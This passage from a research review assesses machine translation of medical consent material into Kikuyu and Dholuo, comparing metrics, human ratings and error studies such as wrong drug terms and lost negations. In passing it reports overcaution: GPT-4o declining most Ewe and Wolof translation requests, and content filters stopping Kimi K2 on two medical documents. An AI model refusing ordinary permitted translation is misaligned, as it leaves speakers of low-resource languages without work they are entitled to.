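Both methods also depend on an encoder that has learned the language. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) examines what happens when the encoder has not. XLM-RoBERTa, the encoder inside COMET, was trained on 100 languages, including Hausa but not Fongbe, which has 2.3 million speakers. In an encoder that works well, different sentences in the same language have a similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7. Adjovi and colleagues measured more than 0.99 in both languages,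 which means the encoder barely distinguished between sentences. In Fongbe, COMET gave its highest score to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model whose output scored so poorly on BLEU that the researchers did not ask anyone to rate it.

XLM-RoBERTa's training languages do not include Kikuyu or Dholuo either, so Fongbe is the closer parallel.

### Native speakers' ratings

The best evidence on Dholuo and Kikuyu comes from people who speak them. *SSA-COMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSA-MTE, a collection of more than 63,000 human ratings in 13 language pairs. The source text was 1,500 sentences from Global Voices, a news site that volunteers translate, taken from articles on African topics other than war.

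Six systems translated the sentences: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5, Google Translate, and small versions of two open systems, NLLB and M2M-100. Only five were used for Kikuyu, because Google Translate did not support it. M2M-100 did not support Kikuyu either, so Li and colleagues first trained it on 500,000 Kikuyu examples. For Ewe and Wolof, they dropped GPT-4o because it declined to translate more than half the time. Professional translators wrote the reference translations without machine help.

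Two bilingual native speakers with university degrees rated the output in each language. They had to pass a test of 22 translations, two of them repeats to see whether a rater gave the same answer twice. For each translation they highlighted additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated words. They then scored its adequacy, meaning how much of the source's meaning it kept, from 0 to 100. The guidelines fixed four points on this scale:

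- 0: no meaning preserved
- 34: some meaning preserved, with significant parts missing
- 67: most of the meaning preserved
- 100: perfect meaning

Each language received 6,600 ratings, and Li and colleagues gave 300 translations to both raters to measure their agreement. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two people rank the translations in the same order and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. It was 0.776 for Kikuyu and 0.724 for Dholuo, two of the three highest values in the collection, but only 0.107 for Zulu. A possible reason other than careless rating is that systems translate into Zulu fairly well, and it is harder for two people to agree on the order of many good translations than to separate good ones from bad.

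High agreement in Kikuyu and Dholuo may therefore partly reflect how uneven the translations were. Li and colleagues cite English–Kikuyu and French–Wolof as examples of pairs with substantially lower translation quality than well-resourced pairs such as English–Zulu. Kikuyu's lower quality could be partly due to the missing Google Translate output, but Kikuyu-speaking patients also lack Google Translate in their language.

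The scale is poorly suited to judging translations used for consent. If a translation of the sterilisation passage kept the permanence and the failure rate but omitted the sentence about refusal, it would preserve most of the meaning, and a careful rater could fairly give it 67, even though Kenya's Health Act requires that information. In the SSA-MTE ratings, the number of mistranslations correlated with the score at −0.521, and the number of omissions at only −0.265. Omissions may have been rarer, but an average rating is still a weak guide to whether anything is missing.

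### Do the automatic scores agree with the raters?

Li and colleagues next compared the raters' scores with automatic ones. They also trained their own version of COMET, called SSA-COMET, on part of the new ratings, using an encoder already trained on 76 languages common in Africa. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the automatic scores and the raters' scores for individual sentences.

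| Score | Kikuyu | Dholuo |
|---|---|---|
| COMET22, the standard version | 0.263 | 0.361 |
| BLEU | 0.505 | 0.465 |
| chrF++ | 0.599 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to rate the translation | 0.735 | 0.782 |
| SSA-COMET, best version | 0.765 | 0.773 |

If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, these correlations mean that COMET22 would pick the better of two random Kikuyu translations about 59% of the time and SSA-COMET about 79%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Counting matching letters, which takes no knowledge of either language, works much better than the standard learned metric. A company that quotes a COMET score for its Kikuyu translations should therefore say which version of COMET it used.

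SSA-COMET agrees with the raters about as well as they agree with each other, but this probably overstates its accuracy. It was trained on ratings by the same people whose ratings it was tested on, so it could have learned their habits as well as the quality of the translations. Wang and colleagues had earlier collected a separate set of ratings, AfriMTE, on Wikipedia sentences. On that set, SSA-COMET's correlation with the ratings fell to 0.535 for Kikuyu and 0.506 for Dholuo, almost the same as the 0.520 and 0.515 of an older African version of COMET. COMET22 scored 0.202 and 0.062. Consent forms differ from news at least as much as Wikipedia does, so SSA-COMET may be similarly less accurate on them.

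Li and colleagues also cleaned their data by removing translations that were in the top fifth by human rating but the bottom fifth by chrF, and vice versa. This is a sensible way to catch raters who clicked the wrong number, but it would also tend to remove translations that drop a "not", because these overlap heavily with the reference translation and deserve a low human rating. The correlations therefore leave out many of the worst disagreements between the metrics and human raters.

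Without a reference translation, SSA-COMET's correlations on the news sentences were still 0.734 and 0.728. Those correlations are high enough for ranking two translation systems or deciding which translated leaflets a Dholuo speaker should read first, but not for approving a leaflet that nobody has read.

### Results since 2024

The most recent systems in SSA-MTE date from 2024, and developers have since built others for both languages. *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026) describes a small version of NLLB trained further on more than 60,000 sentence pairs in each language.

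| Direction | Dholuo | Kikuyu |
|---|---|---|
| From English (BLEU) | 34.95 | 30.71 |
| Into English (BLEU) | 44.64 | 43.83 |

*The Thiomi Dataset* uses the rule of thumb that a BLEU score between 30 and 50 means usable but imperfect output. The leaflet is translated from English, which is the weaker direction. BLEU somewhat exaggerates the gap between the two directions, because exact matches are rarer in a language with long, variable words, but researchers who use other measures find the same pattern. The central problem in *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that a team at Meta built for 1,600 languages, is that existing models can often understand a language with little data but cannot write it reliably.

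Researchers at Dedan Kimathi University of Technology in central Kenya are building a model specifically for health. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Kariuki, Muguro and colleagues (2026) report training Llama 3.2, a small open model, on 30,000 English–Kikuyu sentence pairs and reaching a BLEU score of 25.21. The Thiomi team used different test sentences, so the two Kikuyu scores cannot be used to tell which system is better. The project's page, Kariuki, Muguro and Maina's *Multilingual Health Large Language Model(LLM) for Low Resource Kenyan Languages*, states the goal of letting patients receive care in their own language and lists the collection of health data as future work. The training sentences came from a general African speech project and from JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witness publications, so for now the model is a general Kikuyu translator intended for medical use.

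Much of the text that exists in these languages is religious. *AfriMMT-EA* (Etori, Ezema and colleagues, 2026) collects 714,490 translation pairs in 53 East African languages, including Kikuyu and Dholuo, and a substantial portion comes from Bible translations and similar sources. The collection also includes some health material. It has far more pairs with Swahili than with English, so a system trained on it may translate a Swahili leaflet better than an English one.

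For the large commercial models, the evidence on Kikuyu and Dholuo is mostly indirect. In December 2025 the company Gooey.AI tested combinations of speech recognisers and models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 on spoken questions in Swahili, Kikuyu and Kinyarwanda. Its page *Low-Resource Language Evaluations* reports 85–96% accuracy, but GPT-5.1 graded the answers against experts' answers in English. The test therefore shows that the systems could understand Kikuyu questions, but not that they could write an explanation in Kikuyu.

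Results in other African languages suggest that the newest models translate from English better than the 2024 ones. For *AfriScience-MT*, Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues (2026) had professionals translate summaries of scientific papers, many of them on health, into six languages. Luganda, a Bantu language of Uganda, is the closest of the six to Kikuyu. From English into Luganda, GPT-5.4 scored 64.3 out of 100 on SSA-COMET with no examples and 70.6 after seeing ten sample translations, while GPT-4o scored 60.7 and 68.0. A hospital could cheaply add ten good Kikuyu translations to its prompt, but whether Kikuyu would improve as much is a guess.

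The same experiments showed another weakness of learned metrics. Several open models had COMET scores that were suspiciously high given their low chrF scores, and Abdulmumin and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had produced fluent text that didn't translate the source. The human translators had to create terms for many scientific concepts, and they reported that the work took up to ten times as long as translating ordinary text. When a language has no settled word for a procedure, two good translators may choose different ones, and a program that compares wording will mark one of them wrong.

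Telling the system which words to use is a partial remedy. *GLOSS-MT* (2026) trained models for Twi, a Ghanaian language, to follow a dictionary that users can edit. When every entry was replaced, the models used 95–97% of the new terms without retraining. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Google Translate still scored higher overall. A Kenyan hospital with a similar tool could choose the Dholuo translation of "permanent" once and have it appear in nearly every leaflet, but the dictionary would not stop the system from leaving out a "not".

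Scores for other African languages can't be used to estimate a score for Dholuo. Adjovi and colleagues had human raters score translations from the same three commercial models in two languages, and the ratings were 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 for Hausa but 1.0 to 2.2 for Fongbe. The raters also preferred GPT-4o Mini in Hausa, although Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on every automatic metric. Only three people per language rated 50 sentences, so the exact order of the models may not hold up, but the gap between the languages is too wide to be due to chance.

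### Medical documents in eight languages

The most encouraging medical results come from *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), which tested four frontier models from late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Each model was asked to translate 22 English documents for American patients, half of them vaccine information sheets and half American Cancer Society leaflets, into Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese, Korean, Arabic, Tagalog and Haitian Creole. The models completed 702 of the 704 translations, and content filters stopped Kimi K2 on the other two.

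The low-resource languages were Tagalog and Haitian Creole. Anyaegbuna and colleagues evaluated the output with five automatic checks, each meant to make up for a weakness in the one before. No bilingual person rated any of the output.

| Check | What they compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | the original English, and the output after the same model translated it back into English | average LaBSE from 0.921 (Gemini) to 0.987 (Claude) |
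| Professional reference | the output and a professional translation | average COMET from 0.871 to 0.876 |
| Back-translation by another model | as in back-translation, but a different model translated back | LaBSE changed by −0.0009 on average |
| Agreement between models | different models' translations of the same document | average LaBSE 0.946 |
| English borrowings | LaBSE, and the share of 213 English medical terms left in English | no significant link in the two low-resource languages |

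Back-translating with a different model tests whether a model scores well only because it can reverse its own quirks. Counting borrowings tests whether it scores well by leaving words like "chemotherapy" in English, which makes them easy to translate back correctly. Tagalog translations kept 68% of the English terms, so borrowing could have raised scores. But translations with more English in them did not have higher LaBSE scores, and in Haitian Creole they had lower ones.

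High- and low-resource languages scored about equally well on back-translation, averaging 0.948 and 0.952 (p = 0.066). If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 6.6% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% cutoff for significance. As Anyaegbuna and colleagues point out, failing to detect a difference does not show that the two groups are equal. To show that, they would have had to decide in advance how large a loss of quality would matter to patients, and then demonstrate that the real loss is smaller.

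The finding of "no significant difference" holds for only one kind of measurement in this work, and two of their other checks did find a difference. Measured against professional translations, the high-resource languages had an average COMET score of 0.879 and the low-resource ones 0.837, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The models also agreed with one another slightly less in the low-resource languages (0.937 against 0.945), and least in Haitian Creole. COMET scores are hard to compare between languages, so the size of the first gap may be misleading.

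When the models translated the benchmark's professional translations back into English, the LaBSE scores were 0.92 to 0.94, lower than Claude's and GPT-5.1's scores for their own translations. This gap is more likely to come from how the score works than from the models translating better than professionals. The score measures how reversible a translation is, so a literal translation that returns easily to the original words scores well, while a professional gets no credit for rephrasing a sentence for the reader.

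Agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it looks. The four companies train their models separately but on much of the same web text, so a common mistake in that text could appear in all four translations. The documents are public, so the models may also have seen them and their professional translations during training. However, shuffling the sentences made no significant difference to scores in 83% of the combinations of model and language, though Claude's Tagalog score fell by 6%.

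High scores do not rule out dangerous errors, which is the most important limitation for consent. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss invented doses or the difference between "take" and "do not take". They tested no consent forms and conclude that their data cannot support relaxing human review of critical medical documents.

The results apply only loosely to a Dholuo or Kikuyu leaflet, because Tagalog and Haitian Creole have much more text online than either language. LaBSE's 109 training languages include Tagalog and Haitian Creole but not Dholuo or Kikuyu, so using it to compare four models' Dholuo translations with one another would produce scores of doubtful meaning. Back-translation could still be scored, because it compares English with English. But a model that reads Kikuyu better than it writes it may guess the intended meaning of a clumsy Kikuyu sentence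 and translate it into correct English, while the patient would have only the clumsy sentence.

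## Mistranslated risks, medicines, numbers and negations

An average score does not show which words a translation got wrong. Leaving out the name of a medicine can put a patient in hospital even if the leaflet reads smoothly, while clumsy wording may do no harm. People who know both languages have to read the output sentence by sentence to find such errors and judge what each could do to the reader.

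In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) tested Google Translate on Amharic and Tigrinya, two Semitic languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea. They used it to translate 1,000 English sentences, 500 for each language. Half came from World Health Organization (WHO) documents and half from a Boston hospital's discharge notes. Native speakers marked whether each translation kept the meaning and rated the clinical risk of any error, from insignificant to life-threatening. A physician who speaks both languages then checked their ratings.

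They judged 46.6% of the hospital translations and 38.5% of the WHO translations inadequate. An ordinary leaflet would probably do better, because Nigatu and colleagues chose sentences to show a wide range of errors. They translated candidates into each language and back into English, and deliberately included some that came back badly changed. Their sample therefore shows the kinds of error better than how often they occur. The hospital notes also produced the more dangerous errors. Among the inadequate Amharic translations, 7.75% of those from hospital notes were life-threatening, compared with a single sentence from the WHO documents.

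### Medical terms

Most of the errors that the raters called high-risk or life-threatening were wrong medical terms. Google Translate made some of these errors repeatedly.

| English term | Language | What the translation meant |
|---|---|---|
| antibiotic | Tigrinya | insecticide |
| gonorrhoea | Tigrinya | diabetes |
| fever | Tigrinya | coughing |
| seizure | Amharic | erosion |
| blood count | Amharic | blood pressure |
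| incision | Amharic | ankle |

When a system replaces a rare term with a more common one, it often chooses a related term, such as the name of a different disease or symptom. In other cases, the system seems to have assembled a word from parts. The Amharic output for "antivenom" meant "anti-nutrients", and the Tigrinya output for "antibiotic" joins "anti-" to a word for insects.

A patient who reads that she had an "erosion" will probably ask what that means, but she has no reason to question "diabetes" where the doctor wrote "gonorrhoea". A swap like this in a list of side effects changes the harm she is agreeing to risk, and the list still looks complete. A worse error replaced an antibiotic with insecticide. According to the translation, the patient had received insecticide through a drip and was going home with more of it to swallow.

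In a 2014 *BMJ* paper, Patil and Davies tested Google Translate on medical phrases in languages including Swahili and found 57% of the translations accurate. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) cite that figure in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* but point out that Google later improved the system. In their own test, native speakers explained 20 translated instructions back to a researcher. The translations kept the meaning in 94% of cases in Spanish and 55% in Armenian. One Armenian translation told patients to take an anti-tank missile instead of ibuprofen for pain, and a Chinese one replaced Coumadin, a blood thinner, with soybean.

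### Omitted words

One Amharic translation of an instruction to take 500 mg of amoxicillin twice a day for seven days kept the dose and schedule but omitted the word "amoxicillin". (Nigatu and colleagues changed the drug names in their published examples to protect the hospital's data.) A Tigrinya translation of a sentence beginning "Thankfully, your symptoms are improving" contained only the thanks. Omissions made up a larger share of the life-threatening errors than of the high-risk ones, because the missing text was often the name of a medicine, a negation or a whole phrase of instructions.

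Translation systems omit words because they choose their output without checking that each source word has been translated. A shorter sentence that skips a rare word can be more probable than a longer one that includes a translation of it.

Omitting a single adjective may remove the warning from a risk disclosure. The WHO wrote that untreated syphilis in pregnancy results in "adverse birth outcomes". The Amharic version left out "adverse", so the sentence seemed to mean that untreated syphilis could lead to births. Similarly, if "serious bleeding" in a consent form is translated as just "bleeding", the form describes something that happens in nearly every operation.

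Newer systems may omit more. *OpenWHO* (Merx, Suominen and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the largest version of NLLB on a WHO course about hand hygiene, in a group of mostly low-resource languages that included Somali. Gemini scored 4.79 chrF points higher on average. When another AI model classified the errors, Gemini had fewer mistranslations and wrong terms but more omissions. An AI model's judgement of Somali or Kazakh is weak evidence, and no human checked it. If the pattern is real, it is bad for consent, because patients cannot notice a missing sentence the way they can sometimes notice a strange word.

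Gemini's advantage over NLLB also depended on translating the whole document at once. When it translated one sentence at a time, it did about as well as NLLB. A hospital could try translating the full consent form in one pass to keep terms consistent, then count the sentences to check that none is missing.

### Negation

The most damaging omission is a lost negation. One translation of a hospital note changed "strict non-weight bearing" (putting no weight on an injured limb) to "strict weight bearing". A negation inside a word can also disappear, as when "immobilize the person completely" became "move the person completely".

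*It's not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) describes four kinds of negation error in the output of systems that entered translation competitions in 2018 and 2019. The news examples in the table come from the paper, and the consent examples are invented.

| Error | In the news | In a consent discussion |
|---|---|---|
| The negation disappears | "Don't run for public office" becomes "you're a candidate for state duty" | "Do not eat before the operation" becomes "Eat before the operation" |
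| The meaning flips | a request to reverse a "not guilty" verdict becomes a request to lift a conviction | "We cannot rule out cancer" becomes "We have ruled out cancer" |
| The negation attaches to the wrong part | "The reason is not the Last Judgment" becomes "The last judgment is not the reason" | "Not all women need a second operation" becomes "No woman needs a second operation" |
| The negated thing is wrong | no exchange of "personal data" becomes no exchange of "personnel" | "We will not remove your ovaries" becomes "We will not remove your womb" |

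The rate of negation errors depended on how the language expresses negation. Hossain and colleagues checked machine translations into English of sentences containing a negation, and found glaring negation errors in 17.2% of those from Turkish, 11.0% from Lithuanian, 8.3% from Russian, 7.5% from German and 2.7% from Finnish. Turkish puts a short syllable inside the verb, such as the *-ma-* in *unutmadım*, "I did not forget". Lithuanian uses a prefix. Finnish has a separate negative verb, which is easy to recognise.

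Human ratings suggest the same difference in translations out of English, which is the direction used for leaflets. The best English-to-Turkish system scored 0.094 on sentences with a negation and 0.308 on the rest, measured in standard deviations from each rater's average. The best English-to-Finnish system scored slightly higher on sentences with a negation (0.569) than on the rest (0.512).

Dholuo negates with separate words, *kik* in commands and *ok* in statements, while Kikuyu mostly uses a verb prefix. If the pattern in European languages holds, translation systems should get negation wrong more often in Kikuyu, though training on Swahili, which also uses verb prefixes, may help. The Dholuo *ok* is spelled like the English "OK", so an English-speaking nurse glancing over a Dholuo leaflet could read it as approval when it means "not".

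These were 2018 and 2019 systems, and current ones surely do better in Turkish and Lithuanian. In the competition tests, 9.6–20% of sentences contained a negation, compared with 27–30% in transcripts of conversations. Medical instructions are full of "do not", so an average score from a news test probably overstates how well a system would handle them.

### Wrong senses, tenses and idioms

Many English medical words have a more common everyday meaning, which appears most often in a system's training data. In the Amharic translation of a note that there was no blood in the patient's stool, "stool" became the kind people sit on. A mass became a collection of things, and in Tigrinya a lack of iron became a lack of steel. "Apply gauze dressing", which contains two such words, became an instruction in Amharic to wear gasoline cloth.

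The sterilisation passage could have the same problem. In most health text, "sterilise" refers to instruments and feeding bottles. If a system translated the word in this sense, the woman would be told that the hospital was going to disinfect her, and she might agree without hesitation. A careful writer can avoid the word, as the consent passage does, but a nurse typing into a phone may not think to do so.

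Choosing the wrong sense of a word sometimes reverses the prognosis. A note described a patient's disease as "progressing" over the week, and the translation described it as improving. A patient deciding about surgery would then weigh its risks while believing that her illness was getting better.

Tense matters because consent comes before treatment. One translation changed "you required blood cell transfusion" to "you will require blood cell transfusion". A patient who objects to transfusions would think she could still refuse one that the hospital had already given her.

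Translating idioms word for word distorts their meaning. When a doctor planned to "wean down this medication", meaning to reduce the dose gradually, the system produced an Amharic sentence about cutting off breasts. A patient might well think the doctor was proposing an operation.

### Numbers and units

Nigatu and colleagues did not need a separate category for altered digits because the number errors they found were in the units. Google Translate turned "5 pounds" into "5 kilograms" in an instruction about what weight change a patient should report to her doctor. Five kilograms is about 11 pounds, so she would wait until the change was more than twice as large. Kenyan hospitals use kilograms, so this error is unlikely there unless they borrow American leaflets.

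Time expressions are a greater risk. In a pilot test, a small version of NLLB translated an instruction to take a medicine every seven hours "around the clock" into Amharic. The translation contained both "every 7 hours" and "every hour". Swahili speakers count the hours from about sunrise, so 8 a.m. is *saa mbili*, "hour two", and Kikuyu and Dholuo speakers commonly count the same way. A system that translated the 8 literally would turn an 8 a.m. appointment into one at 2 p.m. None of the tests described here covered this error.

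AI translation would probably preserve the digits in a figure such as "1 in 200". The words around them are more prone to error, and the reader needs those words to understand that the 200 are women who have had the operation and the 1 is a woman for whom it failed.

### Changing the English first

Improving translation software for Amharic or Tigrinya would require more parallel medical text than exists, so Nigatu and colleagues tried two remedies that do not change the translation system.

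In one approach, a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, rewrote the English in plainer words before Google Translate translated it. This fixed some errors. "Adhesion", which had been translated as a kind of glue, became "tissue bands" in the rewritten English, and the model converted 5 pounds to 2.27 kilograms. But it also invented details. One note mentioned a patient's "stump" without saying which limb it was, and the rewritten version described it as the remaining part of the hand.

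The other remedy, pivoting, was to translate from English into Arabic and then from Arabic into the target language. Arabic is related to both target languages and has far more text available, and in the pilot test only 6% of Google's Arabic translations were inadequate. The Arabic version made the meaning of "progressing" clear, so the final translation was correct. But pivoting also garbled more of the words that the system had spelled out by sound instead of translating.

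Both methods reduced the life-threatening errors in the hospital notes but did not eliminate them. The share of high-risk translations in those notes fell by 3.6 percentage points in Amharic with rewriting and by 6.8 points in Tigrinya with pivoting. The gains were small because the methods only remove ambiguity from the English. They cannot supply a word that the system lacks in the target language, so "antibiotic" was still translated as "insecticide" in Tigrinya under both. Clearer English can make such an error more convincing, since the patient gets an unambiguous instruction to take insecticide.

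Swahili is the natural pivot language for Kikuyu. Translating through it might help with words like "progressing", but the system would still lack the Kikuyu term for "fallopian tube". A Kenyan clinician could also correct the Swahili version before the system translates it into Kikuyu.

### AI and professional translators compared

Errors in machine translation matter less if human translators make just as many. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, compared the two at Seattle Children's Hospital. They divided 34 sets of instructions that the hospital had issued to families into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Professional translators and Azure AI Translator, Microsoft's dedicated translation system, each translated every section into Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. The hospital had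 also considered a large language model but feared that it would invent text.

Other professional translators then rated the sections, each rating both versions of a section without knowing which was which. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could delay or impair care or harm the patient. Pediatricians settled the doubtful cases.

| Language | Sections with a clinically impactful error: AI | Professional | Whole documents with at least one: AI | Professional |
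|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Some of the errors affected information that a consent discussion has to convey. In a section on what to expect after surgery, a warning about "changes in sensation" became a warning about changes in poetry. The translation of an asthma plan omitted the entire instruction to take rescue medicines. A reminder for parents to check the position of a feeding tube before each meal was translated as a reminder to check the test tube.

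Martos and colleagues decided beforehand that a loss of 0.2 points on a five-point scale would matter. In Spanish, the AI's loss in adequacy was 0.08 points, with a 95% confidence interval that ended just below 0.2, so they could conclude that the AI was not meaningfully worse. In Somali, the loss was 1.86 points. Anyaegbuna and colleagues would have needed the same kind of test, with a threshold set beforehand, to show that low-resource languages did as well as the others.

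Martos and colleagues admit that the raters may have recognised the machine's style and marked it down. But a bias large enough to explain the Somali scores is hard to believe, and in Spanish the AI scored significantly lower only for fluency. Microsoft did not offer extra training on the hospital's own documents for the Somali system, but this probably mattered little, since such training improved translations in only one of the three languages in which the hospital tried it.

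The Somali output scored 2.08 out of 5 for fluency, against 3.79 for professional translations, so a Somali-speaking parent would at least notice that something was wrong. A later system that wrote fluent Somali could mislead more people even if it made half as many dangerous errors, because fewer readers would think to question the text.

About a third of the professional Somali translations and more than half of the Chinese ones contained at least one clinically impactful error. A hospital that uses a professional translator for its consent forms therefore still needs someone else to check the translations.

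*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) tested a large language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 100 randomly chosen instructions from Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital whose notes Nigatu and colleagues had used. Two physicians and two interpreters gave the translations average scores of at least 4.8 out of 5 in every category. One reviewer objected to the use of *conmoción cerebral* for concussion in one translation, but the team decided the term was acceptable. The study had no professional translations for comparison. Even so, there is a striking difference between how well the hospital's notes were translated into Spanish and how badly they were translated into Amharic and Tigrinya, although the systems and the selection of sentences also differed.

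### Health messages in an epidemic

In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) evaluated more African languages, mostly with automatic scores. They used 2,100 sentences, largely about COVID-19, with human translations in 36 languages. In May and June 2026 they ran these through Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. They called a system usable for a language if it reached 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++. The table gives the highest BLEU score for translation from English.

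| Language | Best BLEU | System |
|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 44.2 | Microsoft |
| Swahili | 36.5 | Google |
| Hausa | 28.8 | Microsoft |
| Zulu | 20.3 | Google |
| Luganda | 19.9 | Google |
| Kinyarwanda | 18.9 | Microsoft |
| Somali | 18.2 | Google |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 5.0 | Gemini |
| Dinka | 4.5 | Google |

BLEU scores are not strictly comparable between languages, but scores around 5 mean the output is almost useless. Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, is a Nilotic language like Dholuo. Gemini returned nothing for 55% of the Dinka sentences, and for one Fulfulde sentence Claude repeated the same syllables over and over. In both cases, a patient would at least know that the translation had failed.

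Errors were more plausible in translations into English, which a clinician would use to read a patient's words. Gemini repeatedly translated the Fulfulde for "fever" as "frog". A Fulfulde sentence about measures used to count deaths became a claim that people were using tricks to inflate the death toll. A Lingala statement that pregnant women were "not eligible", apparently for a study, became a statement that they were "not permitted to enter". In a real trial, a mistake like this could keep a pregnant woman from learning that the treatment might not be safe for her.

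The choice of tool mattered a great deal in some languages. Microsoft's Lingala score was 28 points above the next best, possibly because its Lingala is very good or because the test sentences were in its training data. Quality also changed over time, and Microsoft's scores from English into Somali dropped significantly in 2026. If a hospital tested a system once and then relied on it for two years, the system could get worse without the hospital knowing.

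Bansal and colleagues used small, cheap versions of Gemini and Claude, and switched off the step-by-step reasoning in the newer GPT models to save money. The largest models may do better, but a Kenyan clinic on a tight budget would probably make the same choices.

### Why frontier models score so much higher

The automated checks by Anyaegbuna and colleagues found little loss of meaning in Tagalog and Haitian Creole, but human raters found a clinically impactful error in nearly every Somali section. The tests differed in several ways.

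| Test | System | Language | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyaegbuna and colleagues | four frontier models | Tagalog, Haitian Creole | computer programs | average similarity of 0.95 after back-translation |
| Carreras Tartak and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Spanish | physicians and interpreters | 1 translation in 100 sent for review |
| Martos and colleagues | Azure AI Translator | Somali | professional translators | harmful or potentially harmful errors in 92% of sections |
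| Nigatu and colleagues | Google Translate | Amharic, Tigrinya | native speakers and a physician | 46.6% of hospital sentences inadequate |

**Language.** In the Seattle study, the share of sections with a clinically impactful error ranged from 7% to 92% across four languages, even though the software and documents were the same. Differences between the raters for each language were too small to explain that range. Tagalog and Haitian Creole may be easier to translate into than their low-resource label suggests, since Tagalog keeps many English medical terms and Haitian Creole takes much of its vocabulary from French. If language is the main cause, Dholuo and Kikuyu should have error rates closer to Somali's than to Spanish's with any current system. Kikuyu should have somewhat lower error rates than Dholuo because systems can draw on its similarity to Swahili, though published scores so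 far show no such advantage.

Older systems did worse in the same languages. Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which ChatGPT and Google Translate made significantly more clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish or Portuguese. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared three tools from September 2024. Professional translators scored ChatGPT-4 clearly higher than Google Translate in Albanian (3.75 against 3.19 out of 5) but found no significant difference in Portuguese or Vietnamese. The study used only four sets of instructions, so it is weak evidence that the choice of system matters most in languages with little data.

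*Labadain-MedQA* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its reviewers rated 100 medical texts in Tetun, a low-resource language of Timor-Leste, and gave a language model's translations an average of 4.18 for medical accuracy, compared with 4.53 for human translations. That gap is much smaller than the one in Somali. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a test of medical answers in Hausa, also found that a frontier model lost little accuracy, while five small models failed badly. But newer models do not improve evenly across languages. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-5.4 more than doubled GPT-4o's BLEU score in Somali, from 6.9 to 15.5, but did slightly worse than GPT-4o in Luganda, the closest of these languages to Kikuyu apart from Swahili.

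If generation is the main cause, the best current models should make far fewer wrong-word errors in Dholuo and Kikuyu than Google Translate made in Tigrinya. A clinic that runs a small model on its own computer would not get this improvement. That matters more for Kikuyu than for Dholuo, because Google Translate does not support Kikuyu and one of the alternatives is NLLB. In the pilot test by Nigatu and colleagues, NLLB's small version made many more dangerous errors than Google Translate in both Amharic and Arabic.

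Translation quality can vary with the type of document. Anyaegbuna and colleagues used polished public leaflets, whereas hospital notes contain abbreviations, half-sentences and drug names. Even among the leaflets, those on cancer scored higher after back-translation than those on vaccines (0.984 against 0.919). *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports a more extreme case from ancient Greek medicine. Experts judged 87% of the translations from an explanatory work by the physician Galen free of critical errors, but only 43% of those from a previously untranslated work on drugs. The models usually kept the general sense even when they got individual terms wrong.

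By this reasoning, a standard Dholuo leaflet on malaria should be safer than a surgeon's note about one patient. A consent form contains both kinds of text. The printed paragraphs about anaesthesia resemble the leaflet. The line naming the operation, often in abbreviations, resembles the note, and it is the part the patient most needs to understand.

Google Translate scored 47.8 on BLEU for the Amharic WHO sentences that Nigatu and colleagues used, which is high quality on the scale in Bansal and colleagues' work. In Bansal and colleagues' own test, Google Translate's Amharic scored 12.5. The two tests used different sentences and reference translations, but a gap this large means that a single BLEU score is weak evidence of how safe machine translation is for a language. The same caution applies to the scores of 35 for Dholuo and 31 for Kikuyu in *The Thiomi Dataset*.

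Automatic scores work for comparing systems of very different quality. Bansal and colleagues had people rate seven sets of translations into English, and the average ratings had a 0.97 correlation with chrF++. But the raters found critical errors in 7.1% of the sentences from Microsoft's Lingala system, which had passed the threshold for usability. If the measure is the main cause, a frontier model could score well in Dholuo and Kikuyu and still give some patients instructions to take a medicine they should avoid.

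The language and the age of the translation system probably explain most of the difference in how many errors people found. The choice of measure explains why good scores do not rule those errors out. To separate the effects of language and system age, researchers could repeat the Seattle comparison with Kenyan consent forms, a current frontier model and blinded raters who speak Dholuo or Kikuyu. If the age of the systems was the main problem, the model's error rate should come close to that of professional translators, as it did in Spanish. If it stays several times higher, the shortage of text in the two languages is the more likely cause, and waiting for the next model may not help much.

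## Uncertainty, permission and the right to refuse in translation

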